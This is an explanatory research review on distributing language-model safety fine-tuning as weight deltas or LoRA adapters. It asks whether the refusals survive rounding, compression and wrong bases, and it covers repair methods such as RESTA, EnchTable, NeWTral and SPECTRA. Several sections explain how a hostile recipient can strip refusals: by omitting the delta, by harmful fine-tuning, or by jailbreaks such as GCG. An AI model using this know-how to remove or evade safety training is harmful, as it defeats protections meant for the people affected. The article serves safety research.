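# Safety Fine-Tuning Shipped as a Weight Delta: Does It Survive, and Can It Be Removed?

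## What is a weight delta, and what would it mean for its safety to survive?

A weight delta is the difference between the weights of a fine-tuned language model and those of the public model it was fine-tuned from. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. A developer who has fine-tuned somebody else's model can publish only the difference, and anyone who has the original can add the two together to get the fine-tuned model. If part of the fine-tuning taught the model to refuse harmful requests, the delta includes the weight changes that produce those refusals. But the recipient has to add the delta, and may do so incorrectly, not do so at all, or try to keep only some of what it contains.

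### What a delta contains

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues text rather than answering, so it may follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good responses. Safety fine-tuning teaches it to decline or redirect harmful requests. Both kinds of tuning use largely the same methods. The developer can give the model examples to imitate, or use pairs of answers to train it toward the better answer in each pair.

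Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre at Stanford University, made its Alpaca model by training LLaMA 7B, a pretrained Meta model with about 7 billion weights, on 52,000 instruction demonstrations that had cost less than $500 to generate. The training took three hours on eight graphics processors, or 24 processor-hours. Pretraining LLaMA 7B had taken about 82,000 processor-hours, according to figures in LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the announcement of a rival model. Yet in a blind comparison with text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that had written the demonstrations, Alpaca won 90 times and lost 89. The test was small, and the judges were the five student authors, but it suggests that a delta from a tiny share of a model's training can account for much of the model's usefulness as an assistant.

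Written as a formula, the delta is

Δ = fine-tuned weights − base weights,

so that base + Δ gives back the fine-tuned model. The subtraction runs weight by weight, which means that the two models must have the same shape. The base model is the publicly available model to which the recipient adds the delta, usually a pretrained model without safety training.

What Δ holds depends on which model one subtracts. Suppose a lab instruction-tunes a pretrained model P into a chat model C, and then gives C safety fine-tuning, which produces S. If C is public, the lab can ship S − C, which holds safety fine-tuning and nothing else. Call that a safety delta. If only P is public, the lab has to ship

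S − P = (S − C) + (C − P),

a joint delta, in which safety fine-tuning and useful training share one file. The recipient sees only the total. Each number in the file is a sum of two contributions, and nothing marks how much of it came from which stage. A lab that mixes refusals and ordinary instructions in a single training run never produces a C in the first place, and then even the lab has no record of the split.

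### How deltas came to be shared

Teams began releasing deltas as a way around a licence. Alpaca, released on 13 March 2023, and Vicuna, released on 30 March, were both built on Meta's LLaMA weights. LMSYS, a team from several universities, made Vicuna by fine-tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* allowed licensees to distribute the weights and works derived from them, but only for their own non-commercial research and with no right to sublicense. A download open to everyone is hard to reconcile with those terms.

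A delta let each team publish its own contribution and leave recipients to get LLaMA from Meta. LMSYS released the first version of Vicuna as delta weights "to comply with the LLaMA model license", according to the documentation for FastChat, its software for running Vicuna. LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* stated that the delta "cannot be used directly" and that users had to apply it to the original LLaMA weights. The Stanford group behind Alpaca did the same two weeks after Vicuna's launch. The upload history of Tatsu Lab's *alpaca-7b-wdiff* (2023) dates the "weight diff" to 13 April, and Tatsu Lab's *Stanford Alpaca-7B* page explained how to rebuild the model from it.

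LMSYS released Vicuna as a delta for less than three months. Starting with version 1.3 in June 2023, it provided merged weights, in which the developer has already added the delta to the base, so only the sum is visible. In August, LMSYS moved Vicuna to Llama 2, Meta's successor model.

These early releases are history now, and neither of them was much of a test for safety in a delta. Stanford CRFM stated that it had not designed adequate safety measures for Alpaca, and LMSYS that it had not sufficiently optimised Vicuna to guarantee safety. What protection there was sat elsewhere. Both teams ran public demos behind OpenAI's moderation filter, and the Stanford team also watermarked its demo's outputs, while acknowledging that users could get around these measures once they had the weights. Anyone who rebuilt either model from its delta received no filter. (Vicuna probably did pick up some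 habit of declining from ChatGPT's side of the conversations, in which case its delta was a joint delta by accident.)

A 2023-style delta saves no space. At 16-bit precision, each weight takes two bytes, so a model with 7 billion weights takes 14 GB. Its uncompressed delta has one number for every weight, so it takes another 14 GB. According to FastChat's instructions, rebuilding the 7-billion-weight Vicuna requires around 30 GB of memory and the 13-billion-weight one around 60 GB, which is roughly what the base model and delta take up together.

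Most deltas that people share today are far smaller, because they come from a method called low-rank adaptation. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced it, started from the hypothesis that the change a model needs in fine-tuning is much simpler than the model itself. The developer freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product serves as the delta:

W = W₀ + BA.

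For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-16 adapter consists of B, which is 4,096 by 16, and A, which is 16 by 4,096. Their product has the full 4,096 by 4,096 shape, but every row is a mixture of the 16 rows of A. A full delta would hold 16,777,216 numbers, while B and A together hold 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072, or 0.78% as many. Llama 2 7B has seven matrices in each of its 32 layers, and a rank-16 adapter on all of them comes to about 40 million numbers, or 80 MB at 16 bits. For a much smaller model of about 700 MB, Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives the example of an adapter of about 6 MB.

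The recipient of a LoRA adapter can keep it as a separate file and load it alongside the base model, or compute W₀ + BA once and store the result as merged weights. The merged model runs exactly as fast as an ordinary fine-tuned one, but anyone who receives only the merged weights cannot tell what the adapter changed.

Adapters now exist in very large numbers. Hugging Face (2026), whose Hub is the main public site for sharing models, reported that the Hub had grown to more than 2 million public models in 2025, with users increasingly making their own fine-tuned models and adapters. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) put the number of LoRAs on the Hub at "hundreds of thousands". An undated table on the Hub, *hf derivatives monthly*, covers the 20 organisations whose models other people build on most. Its rows sum to 225,716 adapters, of which 94,320 are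 for Alibaba's Qwen models. Some of the 225,716 have nothing to do with language, since about 48,500 are for models from Black Forest Labs and Stability AI, which are known mainly for image generators. The table is probably more recent than Hugging Face's March 2026 report, because it lists 134,553 derivatives of Qwen and the report gave "more than 113,000".

Very few of these adapters are made for safety. Most adapt the model to a style, a task or a language, and many are applied to a base model that its developer has already fine-tuned for safety.

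### Safety as an update that customers install

In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) propose shipping safety in much the same way. They complain that vendors release major versions of a model perhaps once or twice a year, and that in between customers run models with known safety gaps. They propose that the vendor train a small file, a "policy patch", which the customer applies locally to a model already in service.

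The patch is a learned prefix to the input. A language model first turns each token of a text into a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 2 7B). An ordinary instruction such as "give safe answers" can only use the lists that correspond to real words. Arif and colleagues instead train the numbers directly, without that restriction, for 50 imaginary tokens placed before every user's request, where they influence everything the model computes after them. For Llama 2 7B, the prefix contains 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 numbers, about 0.003% of the model's size.

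Training has two steps, and the old model's weights stay frozen through both. The vendor needs only the written answers of a safer reference model, so it can use a competitor's model reached through an API. The first step trains the patch to make the old model reproduce those answers. The second trains the patch on pairs of answers, to prefer the reference model's over the old model's. The first step alone gave fluent text but little safety, while the second alone gave safety but poor text.

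Unlike a weight delta, the patch changes the model's input and leaves every weight as it was, so Δ is zero. The prefix can't be merged into the weights by addition, so whoever runs the model has to supply it with each request. Like a safety delta, though, the patch is a protective part that comes separately from a model that works without it.

On toxicity the patch worked well for its size. The test used openings of sentences that tend to draw toxic continuations, and counted how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. For Llama 2 7B this rate fell from 99.2% to 12.5%, below the 46.7% of the reference model itself. For Llama 3 8B it fell from 98.3% to 45.8%, and there the text also became clearly less fluent. Arif and colleagues also compared the patch with LoRA adapters on Llama 2 7B:

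| Form of the update | Numbers stored | Share of the model | Reduction in toxicity | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapter, rank 16 | 40.0 million | 0.59% | 73.08% | 24.0% |
| LoRA adapter, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 0.04% | 69.23% | 22.5% |
| Policy patch | 0.2 million | 0.003% | 69.23% | 2.5% |

They emphasise that the patch is about 200 times smaller than an adapter, but that figure applies to the rank-16 adapter. The rank-1 adapter did exactly as well as the patch and is only about 12 times larger. The adapters presumably took longer to run because they were kept separate from the weights, since a merged adapter adds no running time. So the patch's advantage over a small adapter is mostly convenience. All the models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and none has more than 13 billion weights.

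Arif and colleagues list as advantages of the patch that a customer can attach and detach it at will and roll it back easily. This helps when a vendor ships a faulty update, but it also means the patch can't restrain a customer who wants to remove it.

### Four questions, and who is asking

Whether safety "survives" in a delta can mean four things, and evidence on one of them often says little about the others.

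Faithful delivery is about whether safety survives when a recipient applies the delta as intended. Adding an exact delta to an exact copy of the right base model reproduces the fine-tuned model, including its refusals, apart from rounding. The question is open only because deltas often don't arrive intact. For instance, distributors compress them, and compression that preserves ordinary skills might not preserve refusals.

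Omission means running the base model without the delta. It takes no skill, because anyone who can use the delta already has the base. Nothing in the delta can prevent omission, because the delta is never loaded. A recipient who omits a safety delta loses only the safety, but one who omits a joint delta also loses the instruction following and is left with a model that continues text.

In selective removal, the recipient wants to remove the refusals but keep the useful abilities that the delta added. If Δ were the sum of a useful part and a safety part, the recipient would want the base plus the useful part, but would know only the total, Δ. Only experiments can show whether Δ divides this way or whether the two kinds of training become entangled in the same weights.

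When a developer publishes merged weights and keeps the base private, a recipient who wants the base must recover it from the sum of the base and the delta, without having either one separately. This problem doesn't arise when the release is a delta, because the base is already public. Recovery is also different from selective removal, and a recipient can succeed at one and fail at the other. For example, someone with merged weights may manage to suppress a model's refusals without learning anything about what the model was like before safety fine-tuning.

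It also matters who the recipient is. An honest recipient follows the instructions and wants the model that the developer tested, so the only doubt is whether they get that model. If something breaks on the way, both the developer and the recipient would want to know.

A careless recipient means no harm and gets the procedure wrong. The commonest mistake seems to be the wrong base. Adding Δ to some other model B′ in place of the right base B gives

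B′ + Δ = fine-tuned model + (B′ − B),

so the result is off by the whole difference between the two bases. That may be slight for two neighbouring versions of a model and ruinous for two unrelated ones. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) drew 80 public adapters at random, 40 for each of two model families, and checked whether each would work on the base that the auditors had specified. Six did. Of the adapters that loaded at all, 66% belonged to a different base, and another 18% contained numbers so close to zero that adding them would change almost nothing. This is less damning than it sounds, because many of the mismatched adapters may be perfectly good on their own base, and the audit was about adapters in general rather than safety adapters. But it gives a fair idea of what happens to people who download an adapter and do not check. A safety delta with near-zero numbers would be the nastier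 case, since the recipient would believe the model protected and would in effect be running the base.

Combining updates can also undo a safety gain, even when each update is well intended. Arif and colleagues trained one patch against toxicity and one against gender bias. The toxicity patch alone lowered Llama 2 7B's toxic rate to 43%, but with the average of the two patches the rate was 100%, the same as with no patch.

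A hostile recipient wants to remove the refusals and can alter any of the weights on a private machine, as many times as they like, without the distributor seeing. Meta's LLaMA license forbade licensees to circumvent or remove protections that Meta used with the software, but such a clause mainly restrains people who intended to comply. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard holds against someone who can alter the weights. A delta can have excellent fidelity when honest recipients use it and still have no tamper resistance.

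### How to tell whether the refusals are gone

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. The term comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering. When the attack is a change to the model's weights, the tester can make the harmful requests directly, without a trick. Arif and colleagues, for example, gave each model 320 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and used another model, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, to judge whether each reply was unsafe. On three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the patch brought the attack success rate to about the level of the reference model.

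A rate of this kind treats every reply as a yes or a no. A model that says "certainly" and then produces two vague sentences may count the same as one that gives a full and workable answer. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a finer score, in which a grading model decides whether the reply is a refusal and then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) sets out the calculation, with refusal equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

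score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2.

Any refusal scores 0. A reply that does not refuse and is rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. The vague "certainly", rated 1 on both scales, also scores 0, although it might well have counted as a success under the attack success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints the rubric.

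The StrongREJECT grader rates whether an answer is convincing rather than correct, so a fluent answer full of errors can score well. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* also gave the grader only the final response, so anything harmful in the reasoning before it would not have counted.

Neither measure is enough without a separate test of ability, because changing a model's weights can damage it, and a damaged model can appear either safer or less safe than it is. Arif and colleagues' gender-bias patch, trained without any toxicity examples, appeared to cut the toxic rate from 100% to zero. But it also made the text far more repetitive, so they rightly did not count the drop as a gain in safety. Studies of removal can make the opposite error. A model may stop refusing only because its output is no longer coherent, which can be mistaken for successful removal.

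Testers therefore also measure general ability before and after the change, for example by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects. For a joint delta, they need to compare the altered model with both the fine-tuned model and the base. If the altered model answers harmful requests but has fallen to the base's level on everything else, the recipient could have got the same result more easily by not applying the delta.

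## Does the safety arrive intact when the delta is applied as intended?

An exact delta on the right base gives back the developer's model, refusals included, so the format itself costs no safety.

In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for eight professional domains, including medicine, law and chemistry, on seven pretrained models with 7 to 72 billion weights. The pretrained models had no refusals of their own, so any refusal had to come from the adapter. The attack success rate was 69.8% with adapters trained on domain data alone and 1.4% with adapters trained on the same data plus safety examples. Both figures average the verdicts of three automatic judges, which did not always agree. On Qwen2.5-7B, one judge flagged 19% of the safety-trained model's replies, while the other two flagged about 1%. Still, the adapters trained on both kinds of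 data were joint deltas, and they clearly gave the pretrained models working refusals.

### What can go wrong on the way

The crudest error is applying the delta to the wrong base, and software may not catch it. Vicuna 1.3 is fine-tuned from the original LLaMA and Vicuna 1.5 from Llama 2. Their 7-billion-parameter versions have matrices of the same shape, so a delta made for one would load onto the other's base without an error message.

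A delta also leaves out the chat template and the system prompt, which both affect refusals. The chat template is the fixed layout of the conversations that developers train a chat model on, and it marks where each turn begins. The system prompt is a standing instruction that developers often add before the user's first message. If the recipient's software uses a different template or drops the system prompt, the weights are right but the inputs differ from those on which the model learned to refuse.

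How much a model's safety depends on its system prompt varies by model. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored models on a scale where 100 means a model refuses every harmful request even after moderate random changes to its weights. Removing the system prompt lowered Llama-2-7B-chat's score only from 85 to 81, but lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1's from 74 to 21. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) give a likely reason in *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*: Mistral relied on a fixed system prompt for safety, whereas Meta trained refusals into the weights. Even a delta that reproduced the Mistral model's weights exactly could deliver little safety, because the weights contained little of it.

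Rounding is harder to notice. Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only about two to three significant decimal digits. Between 1/64 (about 0.016) and 1/32 (about 0.031), it has 128 evenly spaced values, about 0.00012 apart. If an adapter is meant to raise a base weight near 0.02 by 0.00005, the sum is less than halfway to the next value, so it rounds back to the old weight and the change is lost. A change of 0.00007 would round up to about 0.00012.

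A full delta between two bfloat16 models mostly avoids this rounding loss, because every weight of the fine-tuned model is already a bfloat16 value. If that weight has the same sign as the base weight and is between half and twice its size, bfloat16 can also store the difference exactly, and adding it to the base restores the fine-tuned weight exactly. LoRA adapters are more exposed, because the product BA yields changes of any size. If most of an adapter's changes are smaller than half the spacing between bfloat16 values, merging it in bfloat16 applies only part of the delta. The recipient can avoid the loss by keeping the adapter separate or by storing the merged weights at 32 bits.

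### Compressing the delta

Distributors sometimes discard precision on purpose to save memory. A company that serves hundreds of fine-tuned versions of one model can keep a single copy of the base in memory and store each version as a compressed delta. BitDelta compresses a delta by storing only the sign of each number, which takes one bit, and one shared magnitude for each weight matrix.

If a delta has the entries 0.004, −0.001, 0.002 and −0.005, their average size, ignoring signs, is 0.003, so BitDelta stores them as +0.003, −0.003, +0.003 and −0.003. The average is the single size that gives the smallest squared error. BitDelta then adjusts this size slightly to bring the compressed model's outputs on sample texts as close as possible to those of the original fine-tuned model. The signs take about a sixteenth of the space of a 16-bit delta, or roughly 0.9 GB instead of 14 GB for a model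 with 7 billion weights.

In the example, compression enlarges the small changes and shrinks the large ones. The compressed delta is 78% of the original delta plus an error at right angles to it. For a large matrix whose entries follow a bell curve, the 78% becomes 2/π, or about 64%. A distributor can improve fidelity by compressing the leftover errors in the same way and adding the result. In the example, these errors are 0.001, 0.002, −0.001 and −0.002, with an average size of 0.0015. The two-bit version is 0.0045, −0.0015, 0.0015 and −0.0045, with every entry within 0.0005 of the original.

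Liu and colleagues tested what one-bit compression does to safety, but in a setting that is the reverse of a safety delta. Their bases were chat models that already refused, and the deltas carried fine-tuning on harmful data that weakened the refusals. They compared the attack success rate before that fine-tuning, after it, and after compression of the delta:

| Base (a chat model) | Before harmful fine-tuning | After it | After it, with a one-bit delta |
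|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0% | 24% | 2% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0% | 26% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 37% | 93% | 69% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 27% | 24% | 25% |

Compressing the delta undid most of the damage on the Llama models, while Qwen2 had no damage to undo in this test. Compressing the whole fine-tuned model by two standard methods left the rates almost unchanged, at 24% to 28% on the Llama models, so the effect comes from compressing the delta specifically. The 66% reduction in risk reported in the abstract is a fall in an average harmfulness score from 3.34 to 1.13, on a scale that starts at 1.

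Useful learning survived better, but only in part. Liu and colleagues separately fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on ordinary instructions, which raised its accuracy on trivia questions from 48.2% to 63.9%. A one-bit delta kept about 60% of that gain, with accuracy at 57.6%. They call the combination a "free lunch" because the provider saves memory and gets a safer model.

Compression could weaken a safety delta, because it pulled each model back towards its base. This makes the model safer when the base is a safe chat model, but would make it less safe when the base is a pretrained model and the delta holds the refusals. Compression also weakened a harmless behaviour. In another test, the delta taught Llama-2-7B-chat to begin its answer with a fixed, harmless sentence whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The model did so 95% of the time with the full delta and 9% with the compressed one. Refusals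 learned from a small amount of data might fade in the same way.

This is only an inference, because Liu and colleagues did not compress a safety delta. A vendor's safety training is also much longer than their brief harmful fine-tuning, so its changes may be large and consistent enough to survive compression.

The outcome also depends on the kind of compression. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *LANGUAGE MODELS ARE HOMER SIMPSON!*, set a random 30% of the numbers in a delta to zero and multiplied the rest by 1/0.7 to keep the total effect the same. Their deltas came from ordinary fine-tuning that had weakened Llama-2-7B-chat's refusals as a side effect. With full fine-tuning, the share of unsafe answers was 22.2% before the random deletion and 22.0% after it, while accuracy on maths problems went from 31.4% to 31.8%. The deletion preserved the fine-tuned model's behaviour, including its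 weakened refusals, so it would presumably also preserve refusals added by a safety delta.

### Applying part of the delta

A recipient can also apply too little or too much of an exact delta. LoRA software multiplies BA by a scale factor from the adapter's settings, for instance, and a wrong factor gives

base + c × Δ,

with c below or above 1.

Peng and colleagues moved from the pretrained Llama-2-7B to its chat version in 20 steps, adding more of the joint delta each time, and put 80 harmful requests to each intermediate model. The attack success rate was flat near the chat model, so a recipient who got slightly too little of the delta would still get the refusals. This surprised them because fine-tuning breaks refusals so easily that they had thought any change to the chat model's weights might make it less safe.

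The evaluation counted a reply as a refusal if it contained certain stock phrases. At the other end of the line, the pretrained model scored below 100% attack success with the chat model's template, but only because it tended to repeat the system prompt, which contained wording that counted as a refusal. A distributor who checks a delta by counting such phrases could mistake an unmodified base model for a partly protected one.

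They then changed the weights of four chat models in random directions, scaling the change in each layer to the size of that layer's weights. Small changes left the refusals as they were. Past a certain size, refusal collapsed almost in a single step, and once the change exceeded half the size of the weights the models had broken down completely. They named the safe region the "safety basin". Ability behaved differently on exam questions: it was highest at the original weights and declined gradually as the changes grew. The models could still write fluently at points where they had stopped refusing, so a recipient might notice nothing wrong in everyday use. (The basin was also wider in larger models.)

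This is mostly good news for delivery. Rounding errors that behave like random noise are tiny compared with the weights, so they should leave the model well inside the basin. The flat stretch near the chat model also gives some reason to think a large joint delta would survive one-bit compression, despite the pull towards the base model.

But the basin is wider in some directions than in others. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two directions from the chat model. One was Δ, the difference between the chat model and its pretrained base, and the other was the direction in which fine-tuning on harmful data moves the weights. The model stayed safe over a wide range along Δ, but safety broke down quickly along the harmful direction. Safety is therefore relatively tolerant of errors in how much of Δ is applied.

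They describe the danger as movement at right angles to Δ, which seems too broad. As evidence, they report that the harmful directions had a cosine similarity to Δ of only 0.0006, where 0 means a right angle, while random directions had 0.0085. These correspond to 89.97 and 89.5 degrees, so both are right angles for practical purposes. Yet Peng and colleagues found that weights can move far in random directions without the model losing its safety. The danger must therefore come from something more specific than the angle to Δ.

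The idea was still useful in practice. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on data that was up to one-fifth harmful, with a penalty on any weight change off the line of Δ. On average, the resulting models gave unsafe answers to 4.1% of malicious requests, compared with 21.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, and their task accuracy was slightly higher. The penalty restricts all changes off the line, which include the dangerous ones along with many harmless ones.

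Fine-tuning narrows the basin even when the data is harmless. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two newer chat models on 3,000 examples from a harmless instruction dataset and scored them using Peng and colleagues' method. When the examples were chosen at random, Qwen-2.5-7B's score fell from 78.5 to 57.0 and its attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 12.7%. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 67.7 to 52.8 and its attack success rate rose from 3.2% to 9.8%.

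Bach and colleagues ranked the training examples by how strongly each one pushed the weights. Training on the strongest fifth raised Qwen's attack success rate to 18.4%, while training on the middle fifth raised it only to 5.8%. The strongest examples tended to be questions with very short answers, which conflict with a chat model's usual long ones. So a customer who adapts a safe model to an ordinary classification task may make it less safe, even if the data contains no harmful examples.

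### Adding safety to a base that someone has fine-tuned

That customer might hope to repair the model by adding a safety delta afterwards. The model's weights would no longer exactly match the base the vendor used to make the delta, but they would still be close to it.

Bhardwaj and colleagues proposed this repair in 2024 under the name RESTA. It adds a plain weight difference:

repaired model = fine-tuned model + γ × safety delta,

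where γ sets how much of the delta to add. The reasoning is that fine-tuning changes the weights in two ways at once. It adds something useful, and it subtracts some multiple λ of the safety delta. Adding γ times that delta leaves a deficit of λ − γ, which vanishes if γ matches λ.

To get a safety delta for Llama-2-7B-chat, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the refusals out of a copy of the model and subtracted the copy's weights from the original's. The difference between the chat model and its pretrained base was unsuitable because Meta had trained helpfulness and harmlessness together.

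RESTA worked well on the models in its own paper, which fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat for five purposes (instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, coding, and maths) and tested the resulting models on 550 harmful questions. With full fine-tuning, adding the delta cut the average share of unsafe answers from 22.2% to 4.7%, compared with 2.2% for the original chat model. With LoRA, the share fell from 33.6% to 13.2%. Some of these questions had been used to build the delta, but the improvement was about as large on three other sets of questions. Ability fell only slightly. On coding problems, the fully fine-tuned model's score went from 18.3% to 17.7%, and the LoRA model's from 15.9% to 14.6%. These tests all used γ = 0.5. On the Chinese model, safety kept improving as γ was raised to 1, with little loss of ability.

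RESTA did less well in a later test. In *ENCHTABLE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied it to three public models that other people had fine-tuned from Llama 3 8B, and compared it with their own method, EnchTable. The figures below are for the EnchTable variant that changes only the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, the strongest of the three variants on safety.

| Specialised model | Unsafe answers: untreated | With RESTA | With EnchTable | Task score: untreated | With RESTA | With EnchTable |
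|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80.2% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 67.4% | 61.6% | 64.4% |
| Maths | 47.1% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 59.7% | 44.3% | 59.6% |
| Medicine | 8.3% | 23.3% | 0.2% | 73.7% | 61.7% | 73.8% |

RESTA made the medical model nearly three times as unsafe and lowered its accuracy by 12 points. On a Mistral model it had almost no effect, with 64.8% unsafe answers before and 64.5% after. So adding a fixed safety delta to a model from another source can work very well, have no effect, or do harm, and the recipient would have to test the model to find out which.

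EnchTable also adds a weight difference, but prepares it more carefully. In making the delta, Wu and colleagues restrict training so that the model's output changes in proportion to its weights. Deltas made in this way should interfere less with others when someone adds them together. Then they rescale the delta for each model that receives it. The first factor is

α = 0.1 × (size of the task delta) / (size of the safety delta),

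so the safety change starts at a tenth of the size of whatever fine-tuning did to the model. A second factor reduces it further in layers where the two deltas use overlapping directions.

Both the special training and the rescaling were necessary. On the coding model, adding the specially trained delta without rescaling left 80.6% of answers unsafe and did not change the coding score, presumably because the raw delta was too small to have an effect. Rescaling a delta from ordinary training left 63.7% unsafe. Using both steps left 2.9% unsafe in the variant that changes only the attention layers. When Wu and colleagues raised the factor from 0.1, the unsafe rate reached its lowest point at about 0.12 and then rose again. The Mistral model still gave 15.0% unsafe answers after EnchTable.

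Arazzi and colleagues suggest why one fixed delta does not suit every model. For each of eight domains, they had two adapters for the same base, one trained with safety data and one without, and they subtracted one from the other to see what the safety data had changed. These differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.028 between domains, which means that the weight change that made an adapter safe in one domain, such as medicine, was almost unrelated to the change that did so in another, such as law.

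This fits the erratic results and led Arazzi and colleagues to drop the fixed delta, but it does not prove that a fixed delta must fail. Different weight changes can produce the same refusals, and RESTA worked on several quite different tasks. Arazzi and colleagues' method, NeWTral, is a neural network that takes in a finished adapter and outputs a rewritten one. They trained it on pairs of adapters with and without safety data, so the recipient needs neither kind of data. Across the seven models, NeWTral reduced attack success from about 70% to about 13%. The adapters' accuracy on questions in their own field fell by 3.7 points on average, compared with 2.8 for adapters trained with safety data from the start.

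The 13% comes from adapters that Arazzi and colleagues trained themselves. On 14 adapters downloaded from Hugging Face, coherent harmful answers fell only from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve adapters improved and two got slightly worse. Five of the 14 were at a disadvantage because their publishers had made them for a different base model than the one tested. NeWTral also needs separate training for every base model, and a publisher with a copy of it can prepare an adapter that defeats it.

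Although the weight changes differed so much between domains, their effect inside the model was similar. A model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while it reads a text, and refusal seems to depend largely on how far they extend in one direction. NeWTral moved the activations much further along that direction for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, build their repair on this direction. Their method, SPECTRA, edits the weights without adding a difference between two models. They find the refusal direction r in the original chat model, as the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Then they change selected weight matrices W of the fine-tuned model:

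new W = W + α r rᵀ W̃.

W̃ is the part of W that is most active on harmful requests. The rest of the formula measures how far W̃'s output points along r and pushes it further the same way, with a strength set by α. A harmless request hardly activates W̃, so the output for such a request should barely change.

SPECTRA was tested on five specialised versions of Llama-2-7B-chat and Gemma-2-9B-it. Before SPECTRA was applied, four of the five still refused almost every plain harmful request, so there was little to restore. The models were more vulnerable to jailbreaks and to harmful questions from their own fields. On questions from the model's own field, SPECTRA cut the attack success rate from 71.8% to 7.0% for the financial Gemma model and from 28.8% to 11.6% for the medical Llama model, but hardly changed it for the financial Llama model (8.5% to 7.1%). With SPECTRA applied, the automated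 jailbreak GCG succeeded at most 1% of the time against both Gemma models, but still succeeded 43% of the time against the legal Llama model and 47% against the financial one.

Ability held up well on single-question tests. Both medical models kept exactly the same scores on two medical exams, and the largest loss on any of these tests was 5 percentage points, when the financial Gemma model fell from 91% to 86% on yes-or-no questions. Results were erratic in conversations of several turns, where all the models had scored low to begin with. The financial Gemma model's score for keeping to earlier instructions fell from 29% to 13%, while the medical Gemma model's score rose from 10% to 24%. Chhabra and colleagues also gave each model 1,000 harmless instructions to check whether the repair made it refuse too much. False refusals rose by at most 1.3 percentage points.

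But SPECTRA would be awkward to ship as a ready-made file because the edit depends on the fine-tuned model's weights and activations. Chhabra and colleagues also chose the edit's strength and the size of W̃ separately for each model.

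## Can the recipient get back to the base model?

The recipient of a weight delta can always get back to the base model by leaving the delta out. This is harder when the developer has published only merged weights, but a recipient can sometimes still recover the original weights, or at least make a model that behaves much like the base.

### Leaving the delta out

The argument that omission always works has three premises:

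1. A delta has no effect until the recipient's software combines it with the base weights.
2. To combine them, the recipient must have a complete, working copy of the base.
3. The recipient decides what their own machine loads.

The recipient can therefore run the base model exactly as it was before the delta existed. This doesn't depend on the model's size or on how the developer trained the refusals, so a better delta would not prevent it.

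A developer can prevent recipients from leaving out the delta only by keeping control of the machine that runs the model or of the base weights. If a hosting company runs the model and customers only send it requests, the host decides whether to load the delta. If the developer publishes only merged weights, the recipient has no separate base to run. Neither option works for a base that is already public. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that nobody can recall all the copies of published weights or make sure that every copy receives safety updates. A safety delta for a public model is one such update, so it protects only the copies whose owners install it.

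A recipient who omits the delta is left with the base model, which may already have some fine-tuning. Suppose again that P is a pretrained model, C is P with instruction tuning, and S is C with safety fine-tuning. Omitting the safety delta S − C leaves C, which still follows instructions, while omitting the joint delta S − P leaves only P. Omitting an adapter made for a chat model that already refuses harmful requests leaves those refusals in place.

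### How harmful is the base on its own?

*Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested four base models of about 7 billion weights and a safer fine-tuned version of each. All the models received an instruction to behave maliciously, so the figures apply to a user who is trying to get harmful output. On average, 21.3% of replies from the pretrained Llama-2-7B were harmful, compared with 2.1% from its chat version.

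These averages are low partly because half the requests were harmless. Zhou and colleagues took 200 harmless and 200 harmful requests from each of three collections and had two automatic graders judge every reply. The last two columns of the table below show their results averaged over the harmful requests alone.

| Base | Fine-tuned version | All requests: base | All requests: fine-tuned | Harmful requests: base | Harmful requests: fine-tuned |
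|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | Vicuna 1.3 | 19.5% | 5.5% | 31.7% | 10.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat | 21.3% | 2.1% | 32.1% | 3.4% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 15.3% | 11.1% | 27.1% | 20.8% |
| Alpaca (a reproduction) | Beaver | 27.4% | 9.0% | 42.0% | 16.7% |

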